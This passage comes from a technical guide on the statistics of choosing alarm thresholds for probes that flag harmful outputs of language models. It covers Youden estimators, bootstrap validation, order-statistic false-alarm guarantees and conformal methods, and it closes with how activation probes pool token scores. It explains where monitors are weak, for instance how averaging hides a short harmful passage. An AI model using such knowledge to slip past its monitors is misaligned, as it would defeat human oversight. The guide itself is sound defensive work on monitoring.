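Without a usable threshold, the next option is to assume a shape for each group's scores, usually the normal curve. The team computes the mean and standard deviation of the positives (μ₁ and σ₁) and of the negatives (μ₀ and σ₀). The Youden threshold is the point between the two means where the fitted curves cross:

t = [μ₁σ₀² − μ₀σ₁² − σ₀σ₁ √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₀² − σ₁²) ln(σ₀²/σ₁²))] / (σ₀² − σ₁²)

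If the standard deviations are equal, t is halfway between the means.

For the 15 labelled outputs in the earlier hand calculation, the empirical method produced a tie between 0.7 and 1.4. The harmful outputs have a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.91, and the safe ones have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.93. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 1.03, close to the true value of 1.00. This is partly luck, since the typical error with so few cases is about 0.27.

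The fitted threshold is steadier because every case contributes to the means, whereas the empirical method depends on the few scores near the crossing point. Its error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size instead of the cube root. These are the approximate typical errors in the running example:

| Outputs in each group | Empirical method | Fitted normal curves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
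| 400 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3,200 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The empirical method would need about 1,100 outputs in each group to match the fitted curves with 50. Similarly, in Thiele and Hirschfeld's simulations with normally distributed scores, the empirical method with 1,000 cases had about the same error as the normal method with 30.

This advantage disappears when the assumption is wrong, and collecting more data does not help. In one of the lognormal distributions that Thiele and Hirschfeld simulated, the true Youden threshold is 13.9, but the fitted normal curves cross at about 19.2 even in an unlimited sample. Using that higher threshold lowers J from about 0.20 to 0.17.

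When the scores aren't normal, a transformation can often make the method usable. The Box–Cox family replaces each score y by (y^λ − 1)/λ, or by its logarithm when λ is 0. The analyst finds the single value of λ that brings both groups closest to normal, solves for the threshold on the new scale and converts it back. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. The scores have to be positive. The analyst should still plot both groups afterwards, because no power transformation will turn two separate humps into one.

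Fitted curves can also supply thresholds for rules other than J. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is the score where the likelihood ratio reaches 9.99. The curves fitted to the 15 outputs put it at 2.21, close to the true value of 2.15. But the highest safe score in that sample is 1.7, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail above it, where there are no safe outputs. This is a serious weakness for anyone with a strict limit on false alarms.

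### Smoothing each class with kernels

Kernel smoothing avoids choosing a shape in advance. It replaces each score with a narrow bell curve of width h, averages the curves within each group, and puts the threshold where the two smoothed distributions are furthest apart. A common rule for the width is

h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5)

where s is the group's standard deviation, IQR is the width of the middle half of its scores and n is its size. For the 15 outputs, this gives widths of 0.53 for the safe group and 0.44 for the harmful group, and a threshold of about 0.98.

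The method assumes that the true distributions change little over a distance of h. If h is too large, the method blurs real features, such as a cluster of disguised harmful outputs, and if h is too small, the result is almost as jagged as the raw data.

Fluss, Faraggi and Reiser (2005), in *Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point*, concluded that the empirical method performed worst overall of those they compared. The kernel method was generally best for estimating J, unless a transformation could make the data nearly normal. Results for the threshold were more variable, so their study gives weaker support for using kernels to choose a threshold.

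Klotsche and colleagues simulated samples with three times as many cases in one group as in the other. For a skewed distribution with a true threshold of 3.07, the normal method overestimated the threshold by an average of 0.37 with 80 cases and 0.44 with 400. The kernel method's average error fell from 0.13 to 0.07 over the same range. In one of their mixed distributions, however, the kernel method was nearly as far off as the normal method at every sample size. The empirical method also had a large systematic error on normal data in their simulation. This is hard to reconcile with other work, so the simulation's ranking of that method deserves little weight.

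### Smoothing the metric curve

The normal and kernel methods in cutpointr estimate only the Youden threshold. An operator who wants to minimise a weighted cost can instead compute the cost at every candidate threshold, fit a smooth curve to the results and take its lowest point. The same procedure can find the highest point of J. It assumes the true curve is smooth, which is reasonable for a continuous score but less so for a questionnaire with a dozen possible values.

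Analysts commonly use one of three smoothers:

- LOESS fits a small regression around each threshold, giving nearby points more weight. The software can choose the size of the neighbourhood automatically, but tends to choose one that is too small when there are many distinct scores, so the curve keeps its chance bumps.
- A smoothing spline is a flexible curve with a penalty for bending. Thiele and Hirschfeld know of no penalty that suits data in general, so the analyst may have to tune it by cross-validation.
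- A generalised additive model (GAM) also fits a penalised curve, but sets the amount of smoothing from the data. Its default settings usually work without tuning.

Researchers can choose tuning settings that give the cut-off they prefer. In *Robust cutpoint estimation*, Thiele (2025) uses real data from a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and minimises a weighted count of errors, with one miss counted as ten false alarms. One reasonable LOESS setting moves the best cut-off for women from 2 to 3, and Thiele warns that there are no reliable rules for choosing the setting.

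In the cutpointr simulations, the GAM did best on skewed scores when the groups were well separated and the sample was fairly large. Splines improved on the empirical method but did worse than the GAM. LOESS was among the worst methods on normal scores, although Thiele and Hirschfeld note that it outperformed the empirical method in earlier simulations by Leeflang and colleagues.

Smoothing can also make a threshold look better than it is, because the peak of the smoothed curve is not an observed error rate. The cutpointr package therefore takes the chosen threshold's sensitivity and specificity from the unsmoothed ROC curve.

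### Averaging over bootstrap samples

The last of these remedies uses the empirical method to find the best threshold in each of a few hundred bootstrap samples, then takes the mean. Averaging removes much of the instability caused by one or two cases near the crossing point. The method works for any metric, assumes no particular distribution shape and needs no tuning. In the simulations it did well in small samples from normal distributions, and it was the best method for skewed scores when the sample was small or the groups were poorly separated.

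Averaging the thresholds from many resamples can give one that almost no resample produced. Thiele and Hirschfeld illustrate their package with the same questionnaire data, from 532 people of whom 36 had attempted suicide. The best cut-off was 2 in 777 of 1,000 resamples, and the mean was 2.08. Because scores are whole numbers, a cut-off of 2.08 would flag only people who scored 3 or more. Using the median avoids this problem here, and so would setting each threshold halfway between two neighbouring scores.

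With few positives, the estimators can disagree widely. Among the 140 men in those data, only 9 had attempted suicide. The empirical method flags men who score 3 or more. Thiele obtains a cut-off of 3.17 with the normal method, which means a score of 4 or more, and the kernel method gives 1.32, which means 2 or more. The normal method's cut-off finds 6 of the 9 men with 88% specificity, and the kernel method's finds 7 with 81% specificity, but nine men are too few to show which cut-off is right.

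### Three fair tests

**A separate test set** is the easiest to interpret. The team sets aside some labelled cases at random before looking at any scores, chooses the threshold on the rest, and applies it once to the cases it set aside. This gives an unbiased estimate of that threshold's performance. If the team dislikes the result and adjusts the threshold, the test set has become part of the calibration set.

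**Cross-validation** uses every case both to choose the threshold and to test it. The team divides the cases into, say, ten folds with the same share of positives in each. It chooses a threshold on nine folds, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every fold once. It then calculates the error rates from the combined counts. The team must choose the threshold again each time. If it picks one threshold on all the data and tests that on each fold, it will get the same optimistic figure as it would without cross-validation.

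If the labelled cases also train the probe, the team needs a second layer of cross-validation, and the procedure is called nested cross-validation. Within the nine folds, an inner round of cross-validation scores each case with a probe that did not train on it, and the team uses those scores to choose the threshold. The team then retrains the probe on all nine folds and applies it, with the chosen threshold, to the tenth.

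**Bootstrap optimism correction** estimates the optimism and subtracts it. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* is an example that uses 1,000 resamples and the AUC, and the same steps work for J at a chosen threshold:

1. Choose the threshold on all the labelled cases and record J there. This is the apparent J.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size, with replacement, from the positives and negatives separately.
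3. Repeat the whole selection procedure on the bootstrap sample and record J for the new threshold in that sample.
4. Apply that same new threshold to the original cases and record J again.
5. Subtract the J in step 4 from the J in step 3.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent J.

Step 3 has to include every choice the team made by looking at the data. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide prediction, resets its risk thresholds within each bootstrap sample for this reason. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* did not re-tune its model's settings in each resample, so it describes the optimism it found as a lower bound. A team that tried five selection rules and reported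 the best would have to repeat that comparison in every resample.

The correction can be too small when data are scarce. *Beyond AUC*, a review of cancer prediction models, suggests the .632+ bootstrap in that situation. This method combines performance on the resampled cases with performance on the cases each resample left out. On average, a resample contains 63.2% of the original cases.

The cutpointr package is more conservative and reports performance only on the left-out cases. In the questionnaire data, the median J was 0.76 on the resampled cases and 0.72 on those left out. For the 140 men, J was 0.63 at the chosen cut-off but averaged 0.48 on left-out cases. The kernel method raised that average to 0.54, so its thresholds performed better as well as varying less.

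Cross-validation and the bootstrap measure the average performance of the procedure for choosing a threshold, and the threshold the team uses may perform better or worse than average. With 50 outputs in each group, the empirical method in the running example gives an average false-alarm rate in the high teens, but the middle 95% of chosen thresholds have rates from 6% to 33%. An operator who has to staff a review team needs the rate for the threshold in use, and measuring it requires new cases.

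### Choosing a method for 50, 200 or 1,000 cases

The following advice assumes that at least about one in ten labelled cases is positive. The advice is a judgement based on the results above, and none of the simulations proves it.

| Labelled cases | Choosing the threshold | Testing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Keep an existing threshold. Failing that, fit normal curves after a transformation, or average over bootstrap samples | Use all the cases with the bootstrap, and treat the threshold as provisional |
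| 200 | As for 50, with a kernel estimate as a check if each group has several dozen cases | Cross-validation or optimism correction, plus newly labelled cases if possible |
| 1,000 | A GAM or kernel estimate, compared with fitted normal curves | A separate test set, if it contains at least 50 positives |

Splitting 50 cases in half would leave too few positives on either side. The empirical method is unreliable even with 200 cases. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021), a resampling study of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, found that Youden cut-offs still ranged from 6 to 16 in samples of that size. If the estimators in the middle column give similar thresholds, the choice between them matters little. If the thresholds differ, the team should report that there is too little data to choose between them.

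The number of positives is usually a better guide to precision than the total number of cases. A set of 1,000 cases with 10 positives gives no more information about sensitivity than a set of 20 with 10 positives. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* recommends planning for a 95% interval with a total width of 0.1 or 0.2. For an expected sensitivity of 85%, the usual approximation requires about 200 positives for a width of 0.1 and about 50 for a width of 0.2. If one case in ten is positive, finding that many requires labelling about 2,000 or 500 randomly chosen cases.

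### Intervals for the error rates

Suppose a team fixes a threshold and applies it to a test set of 20 harmful and 80 safe outputs. The threshold flags 17 of the harmful outputs and 8 of the safe ones.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 17/20 = 85% | 62% to 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 8/80 = 10% | 4% to 19% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 0.85/0.10 = 8.5 | 4.3 to 16.8 |
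| Likelihood ratio of no alarm | 0.15/0.90 = 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.47 |

The intervals for the two rates come from the exact binomial method. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the upper limit for sensitivity at 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson score method, another good choice for small samples, gives an interval of 64% to 95% for sensitivity.

A likelihood ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its sampling distribution is lopsided. Taking logarithms makes it more symmetrical. Let TP be the number of flagged positives out of P, and FP the number of flagged negatives out of N. Then

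standard error of ln(LR) = √(1/TP − 1/P + 1/FP − 1/N)

Here the standard error of the logarithm is √(1/17 − 1/20 + 1/8 − 1/80) = 0.348. The 95% interval for the logarithm is ln 8.5 ± 1.96 × 0.348, or ln 8.5 ± 0.683. Since e^0.683 = 1.98, the interval on the original scale runs from 8.5 / 1.98 = 4.3 to 8.5 × 1.98 = 16.8. For the ratio of no alarm, the unflagged counts replace TP and FP. The formula fails if a count in a denominator is zero.

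If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 8.5 means reviewers would see about 118 false alarms for every harmful output flagged, but the interval around that ratio is compatible with anything from about 60 to 230. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 8 false alarms in the data.

For J, *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* (2024) combines the Wilson intervals for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate instead of using the plus-or-minus formula, whose intervals too often miss the true value. The lower limit is J minus the square root of the sum of two squared distances, one from the measured sensitivity to its lower limit and the other from the measured false-alarm rate to its upper limit. In this example, J is 0.75, with an interval from about 0.52 to 0.86.

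All these formulas assume that the threshold was fixed before anyone saw the test cases. If the team chose the threshold on the same 100 outputs, the 17 detections are partly a result of the search. The interval is then centred on the wrong value, and it ignores how much the chosen threshold would vary between samples. With 50 outputs in each group of the running example, the optimism of 0.08 in J is slightly more than one standard error, which alone would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to roughly 80%. Yuan and colleagues found that one of the intervals they tested contained the true J in only 67% to 78% of simulated samples when J was 0.2.

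### An interval for the threshold

A report should also show how much the threshold might have varied, and the most direct way is a percentile bootstrap. The analyst resamples positives and negatives separately at least 1,000 times, finds the threshold in each resample, and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those thresholds. Any smoothing or transformation has to be repeated in each resample.

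Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023) checked how often such intervals contain the true Youden threshold, with samples of 30, 100 and 500. For normally distributed scores, percentile bootstrap intervals using the empirical method contained it 90% to 98% of the time. That is better than the theory of cube-root estimates might suggest, but the intervals were wide.

Two other methods need only the group sizes, means and standard deviations, so a reader can apply them to a published study that gives no interval. The parametric bootstrap simulates new samples from the fitted curves. Used with the normal method, it had almost exactly 95% coverage on normally distributed scores. The delta method uses calculus to estimate how errors in the means and standard deviations affect the threshold. Its coverage ranged from 87% to 95% and was poorest for small samples and weak signals. For the 15 labelled outputs,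 the delta method gives an interval from about 0.53, where the true false-alarm rate is 30%, to 1.53, where it is 6%.

On lognormal scores with 500 cases, the intervals from every method that assumed normality contained the true threshold less than half the time. A narrow interval from fitted curves is therefore not evidence that the curves fit. Thiele and Hirschfeld advise readers who do not know the distribution to repeat the calculation under several plausible ones.

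### Reporting checklist

- What a score means, which way it runs, and whether a score equal to the threshold counts as an alarm.
- How the team selected the labelled cases, how many positives and negatives there were, and which reference check decided their status.
- Whether the threshold was fixed in advance or chosen on these data. If chosen, by which rule and estimator, with all settings and any alternatives the team tried.
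- The base rate and the cost ratio or false-alarm budget behind the choice.
- The counts of flagged and unflagged positives and negatives at the chosen threshold, with intervals for sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the likelihood ratios.
- The same four counts at every threshold, or at closely spaced ones if the score is continuous, for readers with other costs and for later pooled analyses.
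- An interval for the threshold and, if possible, a plot of the thresholds chosen in bootstrap samples.
- Performance on the calibration set and on cases that did not help to choose the threshold, clearly labelled, with a statement of whether the fair test measured this threshold or the procedure that produced it.
- The expected number of false alarms per true alarm at the base rate of the population to be screened.

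## Limiting the false-alarm rate when few safe examples are available

An operator who wants to limit false alarms to 1% needs the threshold that 1% of safe outputs score above. In the running example this is 2.33, which follows from the assumed distribution of safe scores. In practice, a team has to estimate the threshold from a sample, and among 300 safe outputs only about three score above the right one. Those few scores vary a lot from sample to sample, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the calibration set can give a higher rate on new traffic.

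### Why the sample percentile overshoots

The obvious method, picking the lowest threshold that at most 1% of the sample exceeds, usually gives a true false-alarm rate above 1% when the sample has only 100 safe outputs. The threshold is then the second-highest score, because one score in 100 lies above it. The true rate at that score is over 1% whenever fewer than two of the 100 outputs come from the top 1% of the safe population, which happens in 74% of samples.

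| Safe examples | Samples in which the true rate exceeds 1% | Rate exceeded in one sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 65% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 1.2% |

With more data, the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget by a smaller amount, but not much less often. Because the method targets the budget itself rather than a lower rate, the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget about half the time even with a very large sample.

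Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two distributions as the running example. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases, about half of them negative, and set a threshold on each to meet a 5% limit on false alarms. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because nothing was trained in this simulation and averaging the rates in five equal folds gives the rate in the whole sample.

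### The order-statistic rule

The remedy is to aim below the budget by an amount that the sample size determines. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest of m safe scores, and only scores strictly above it raise an alarm. Now consider the score that exactly a share α of the safe population exceeds, where α is the budget. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below that score, which requires that fewer than r of the m safe scores lie above it. Each safe score has an independent chance α of lying above it, so the binomial distribution gives

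chance of breaking the budget = Σ C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. Tong and colleagues call this chance the violation rate. The formula contains nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so it holds for bell curves, skewed scores and scores in several clusters.

Equivalently, if scores are continuous and the threshold is the r-th highest of m safe scores, its false-alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with a mean of r/(m + 1). For each safe score, the share of the safe population that scores higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold's false-alarm rate is the r-th smallest of these m shares.

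The team then chooses an acceptable risk δ, usually 5%, of exceeding the budget and takes the largest r whose violation rate is at most δ. When δ is 5%, this means the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution must be within the budget. If even the highest score fails this test, the team sets no threshold.

With 100 safe outputs and a 5% limit on false alarms, setting the threshold at the highest score leaves a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. The chance is 3.7% at the second-highest score and 11.8% at the third-highest. To keep it below 5%, the threshold should be the second-highest score, which leaves one safe output above it. The sample's 95th percentile would leave five.

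Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used this rule in an audit of probes for AI agents. With the audit's sample sizes, it gives these results at 95% confidence:

| Safe cases | Budget | Cases above the sample percentile | Cases above the order-statistic threshold | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10% | 2 | No threshold | – |
| 69 | 5% | 3 | 0 | 4.2% |
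| 69 | 10% | 6 | 2 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 4 | 8.9% |
| 372 | 5% | 18 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 372 | 10% | 37 | 27 | 9.9% |

The rank depends only on the sample size, the budget and δ, so the team can choose it before scoring any outputs. If the team looked at the scores and then moved the threshold to the third-highest score because there was a convenient gap below it, the calculation would no longer apply.

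### How many safe examples a budget requires

The strictest threshold the rule can set is the highest score in the sample. Its chance of breaking the budget is (1 − α)^m, the chance that none of the m outputs comes from the top α of the population. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

| Budget | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
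| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tong and colleagues give the same formula but swap two of the example sample sizes. They list 45 for a 10% false-alarm limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

The 95% column is close to 3/α, which is another form of the statistical "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in m independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/m. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. When the threshold is the highest score among m safe outputs, none of them scores above it, so the limit on the false-alarm rate is also about 3/m. A team can use this to check claims mentally. For example, 500 safe examples with no alarms are too few to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, because the limit is about 0.6%.

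A team with too few safe examples can accept a larger false-alarm budget or less confidence. With 100 safe examples, setting the threshold at the highest score keeps the false-alarm rate within 3% at 95% confidence, or within 1% at only 63% confidence. If neither is acceptable, the team can go without a threshold for a while and have reviewers read, say, the 50 highest-scoring outputs each day. This fixes the number of alarms and needs no calibration, but an alarm may come hours late, and reviewers read 50 outputs even on days when nothing is wrong.

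Safe examples are often scarce because outputs have to be labelled, but when harmful outputs are rare, the team may not need to label any. It can draw 299 outputs at random from the traffic and treat them all as safe, although in the running example there is a 26% chance that at least one is harmful. The rule then limits the share of all traffic that the probe flags. The false-alarm rate is no higher than that share, because any useful probe flags harmful outputs more often than safe ones. A harmful output in the sample can only raise the threshold, which reduces sensitivity somewhat. This shortcut works only if the base rate is well below the false-alarm budget. If both were 0.1%, harmful outputs would have many of the highest scores.

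### What the guarantee costs in sensitivity

A threshold that rarely exceeds the false-alarm budget usually leaves part of it unused. With 299 safe examples and a 1% budget, the threshold is the highest safe score, and its expected false-alarm rate is 1/300, or 0.33%. In the running example, sensitivity at that rate is about 24%. An operator who knew the distribution could use the whole 1% and catch 37% of harmful outputs. Per 100,000 outputs, the cautious threshold therefore catches about 24 harmful outputs instead of 37.

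| Safe examples | Safe examples above the threshold | Expected false-alarm rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.40% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| Known distribution | – | 1.00% | 37% |

A threshold set at the highest score among 299 safe outputs also varies widely from sample to sample. In the middle 95% of samples, its false-alarm rate ranges from less than 0.01% to 1.2%, and its sensitivity from 4% to 40%. One unusual safe output with a score of 3.8 would make the probe nearly useless, although the false-alarm guarantee would still be correct.

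Because ranks are whole numbers, adding a few safe examples can lower sensitivity. Under the rule, the threshold stays at the highest score until there are 473 examples, when it can move to the second-highest. With 472 examples, the expected false-alarm rate has dropped to 0.21% and sensitivity is about 19%. One more example raises sensitivity to 26%. A team should therefore plan for 299 or 473 examples rather than a number in between.

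The guarantee matters most when an alarm blocks a customer's work. If alarms only go to a second classifier with spare capacity, the sample percentile may be good enough, since the operator will soon see the true alarm rate in the traffic and can adjust the threshold.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction needs fewer safe examples but gives a weaker guarantee. If a new safe output comes from the same population as the m calibration outputs, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in their joint ranking, so its chance of scoring above the r-th highest calibration score is at most r/(m + 1). The method sets the threshold at that score, using the largest r that keeps this chance within the false-alarm budget. For a 1% budget, 99 safe examples are enough.

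The 1% here is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Any one threshold can have a rate well above it, as a comparison for the 1% budget makes plain:

| Safe examples | Average guarantee: examples above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | 95% guarantee: examples above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | No threshold | – |
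| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 46% | 4 | 3% |

With 1,000 safe examples, the threshold guaranteed to limit the false-alarm rate on average leaves nine examples above it, one fewer than the sample percentile would.

Conformal risk control extends the same idea from false alarms to other kinds of loss. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it to flag sentences in machine-written medical summaries that the source text does not support. They require n/(n + 1) times the measured loss, plus 1/(n + 1), to be at most the target, where n is the number of calibration documents. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, this reduces to r/(m + 1) ≤ α.

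For important content that a summary leaves out, Bedi and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that the risk was within the target, so they used a different method, Learn-Then-Test. The analyst lists candidate policies in a fixed order before seeing the outcomes, starting with the safest, then runs a statistical test on each in turn for evidence that its risk is within the target, stopping at the first failure. With a target of 15%, the method needs at least 19 documents, by the same formula as above, while six would satisfy the condition for an average guarantee. Over five data sets, the average risk on held-out documents was between 2.0% and 10.4%, and Bedi and colleagues attribute the gap below the 15% target to the demand for confidence.

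For a single threshold and an exact binomial test, working down from high thresholds in this way gives essentially the same threshold as the order-statistic rule. Learn-Then-Test becomes useful when there are several thresholds. CARE shows the clinician a source sentence only if it scores above one threshold for importance and another for being absent from the summary. Calibrating importance alone and then adding the other condition could invalidate the guarantee, because the extra condition hides some real omissions. When the limit is on false alarms instead, requiring a second probe to agree is safe because it can only remove alarms, but flagging outputs when either probe fires adds them, so the team would have to calibrate the combination.

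An average guarantee suits an operator who sets many thresholds and cares about the total number of false alarms, such as a company that recalibrates a probe every week for each of 200 customers. Some thresholds will be too low and others too high, but the total should be about right. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year can't rely on this averaging, so it has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the 95% version.

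### Wider bounds and fitted tails

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of the measured false-alarm rate at every threshold at once, so the operator can pick any threshold after looking at the whole curve, which the order-statistic rule does not allow. With m safe examples, the margin of error at 95% confidence is √(ln 40 / (2m)). For 299 examples, this is 7.9 percentage points, which is too wide to show that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Showing that would require more than 18,000 examples, even at a threshold with no measured false alarms.

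The margin is so wide because the inequality applies the same margin at every point on the curve. With 299 examples, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for a true rate of 50% but only 0.6 for a true rate of 1%, and the margin has to cover both. Neyman–Pearson classification is the general problem of maximising sensitivity within a limit on the false-alarm rate. Tong and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier methods for this problem, some of which relied on broad bounds that required more data than many applications have, while others risked being too cautious.

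Tail extrapolation needs fewer safe examples than the order-statistic rule but assumes more about how their scores are distributed. The team fits a curve to the safe scores and sets the threshold at the point that 1% of the fitted curve exceeds, raised slightly to allow for error in the fit. If safe scores really are normal, the threshold with 299 examples is about 2.52 standard deviations above the mean, and sensitivity is about 30%, compared with 24% under the order-statistic rule. With 50 examples, which are too few for the order-statistic rule to set a threshold, tail extrapolation sets one at about 2.86 standard deviations, with a sensitivity of 19%.

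If safe scores follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, they look much like a normal curve in the middle but have heavier tails. A threshold set using a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation then has a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% when the budget is 1%, and about 0.5%, or about five times the budget, when the budget is 0.1%.

A more flexible version, based on extreme-value theory, fits a curve only to the highest scores, but it still assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. In a language model's traffic, one safe output in 200 might come from security courses and score as high as a real attack. A sample of 299 safe examples has a 22% chance of containing none of these outputs, and a curve fitted to that sample wouldn't reveal them. The order-statistic bound already accounts for the chance that a sample misses part of the tail. Gao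 avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold for budgets that the observed scores can't support.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safe cases must be independent. If 299 outputs came from 60 conversations, and outputs within each conversation scored nearly the same, the sample would be little more informative than 60 independent cases and would support a false-alarm limit of about 5%, not 1%. Conformal prediction's average guarantee needs only exchangeability, the milder condition that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, but Gao notes that this is not enough for the high-confidence bound.

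The team must not use the same safe examples to build the score and to set the threshold. A probe tends to give low scores to the safe outputs it trained on, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new ones. Tong and colleagues randomly divide the negatives (here, the safe examples) in half, train on one half and all the positives, and set the threshold on the other half. A team with 600 safe examples then has 300 for the threshold, just enough for a 1% false-alarm limit. The team can also repeat the split and have the resulting classifiers vote on each new case. This made the results more stable in experiments, but the proof of the false-alarm guarantee covers only a single split. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the guarantee requires no minimum number of training cases. Training on too few produces a poor score, which lowers sensitivity.

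When a team sets thresholds for several probes on the same safe examples, each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the false-alarm budget. Lowering a threshold also raises measured sensitivity, so a team that keeps the probe with the highest measured sensitivity will tend to favour one whose threshold is too low. The team should choose the probe on other data before setting its threshold.

Tied scores do not invalidate the guarantee if the screen flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Suppose a language-model monitor rates outputs from 0 to 10, and the highest rating among 299 safe outputs is 7, which 12 of them received. The guarantee holds if the monitor flags ratings of 8 and above, but also flagging 7s would have raised false alarms on 4% of the sample. On a coarse scale, however, the strict rule can prevent the monitor from ever raising an alarm, as it would here if just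 one safe output had received a 10.

The safe examples have to come from the population the operator will screen. The bound accounts for chance differences between the sample and that population, but not for changes in traffic after the sample was collected.

### Why none of this limits misses

The bound on the false-alarm rate is calculated from safe examples alone, so it does not measure how many harmful outputs a probe catches. A probe that assigned scores at random would meet the same 1% bound with the same 299 safe examples, but it would flag about as small a share of harmful outputs as of safe ones. An infinitely high threshold meets any false-alarm limit because it flags nothing. Gao therefore does not count zero false alarms as a success when they occur only because there was too little data to set a threshold.

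*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) builds its detectors from safe examples alone, because new attacks keep appearing that no labelled set contains. One of its methods had an AUC of 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and 0.76 on the smaller Qwen2 1.5B. A team could give both detectors the same false-alarm guarantee using only safe examples, but would need to test them on harmful examples to learn that one separates harmful cases from safe ones much better.

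To limit misses, the team can apply the same rule to the harmful examples. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* notes that the two problems differ only in which group is labelled positive. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 90%, the team needs 29 harmful examples and sets the threshold just below their lowest score. In the running example, the expected miss rate is then 1 in 30, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.17 and a false-alarm rate of 43%. Even with unlimited data, the team could not meet both the 90% sensitivity target and a 1% false-alarm limit, because the threshold that catches exactly 90% of harmful cases has a false-alarm rate of 24%.

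Tong and colleagues wanted to limit how often a forecast would miss the start of a state-led mass killing, but only 60 of the 6,365 observations in their data on mass atrocities preceded one. Half of the 60 went into training, leaving 30 for setting the threshold. With 30, no limit below about 7% is possible at 90% confidence. To help choose a realistic limit, they plotted a band showing, for each limit on one type of error, lower and upper bounds on how well the classifier avoids the other type. For their best classifier, a 20% limit on missed killings was compatible with a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%.

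An operator who sets the threshold to meet a maximum false-alarm rate can still bound sensitivity with an exact binomial interval, using harmful examples that were not used in training. The interval holds only for attacks like the ones tested.

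## Choosing thresholds for cheap monitors of AI systems

A probe gives each text a single score, so an operator can set its threshold by any of the rules described so far. But a language model produces text piece by piece, and an agent built on one may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so the operator first has to define what the probe should detect and what counts as one case. The operator then sets a budget and a threshold, and decides what happens after an alarm.

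### How a probe scores a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe scores a token by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant. Developers find the weights by running labelled texts through the model and fitting a logistic regression to the activations, which leaves the monitored model unchanged.

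The labels usually describe whole texts, so a probe has to combine its token scores into one score per text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations over all tokens before applying the weights, which for a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the token scores. Other probes score a text by its most suspicious token or passage.

Suppose two texts have 1,000 tokens each, and ordinary tokens score −1. In the harmless text, one token scores 5. In the harmful text, ten tokens in a row each score 5.

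| Pooling rule | Harmless text with a stray token | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Highest token | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest mean of ten tokens in a row | −0.40 | 5.00 |
| Highest moving average, with half the weight on the newest token | 2.00 | 4.99 |

The mean barely reflects the harmful passage, and the highest token score does not distinguish the two texts. The last two rules separate them well. An attention probe is more flexible because it learns from the training data how much weight to give each token in the average.

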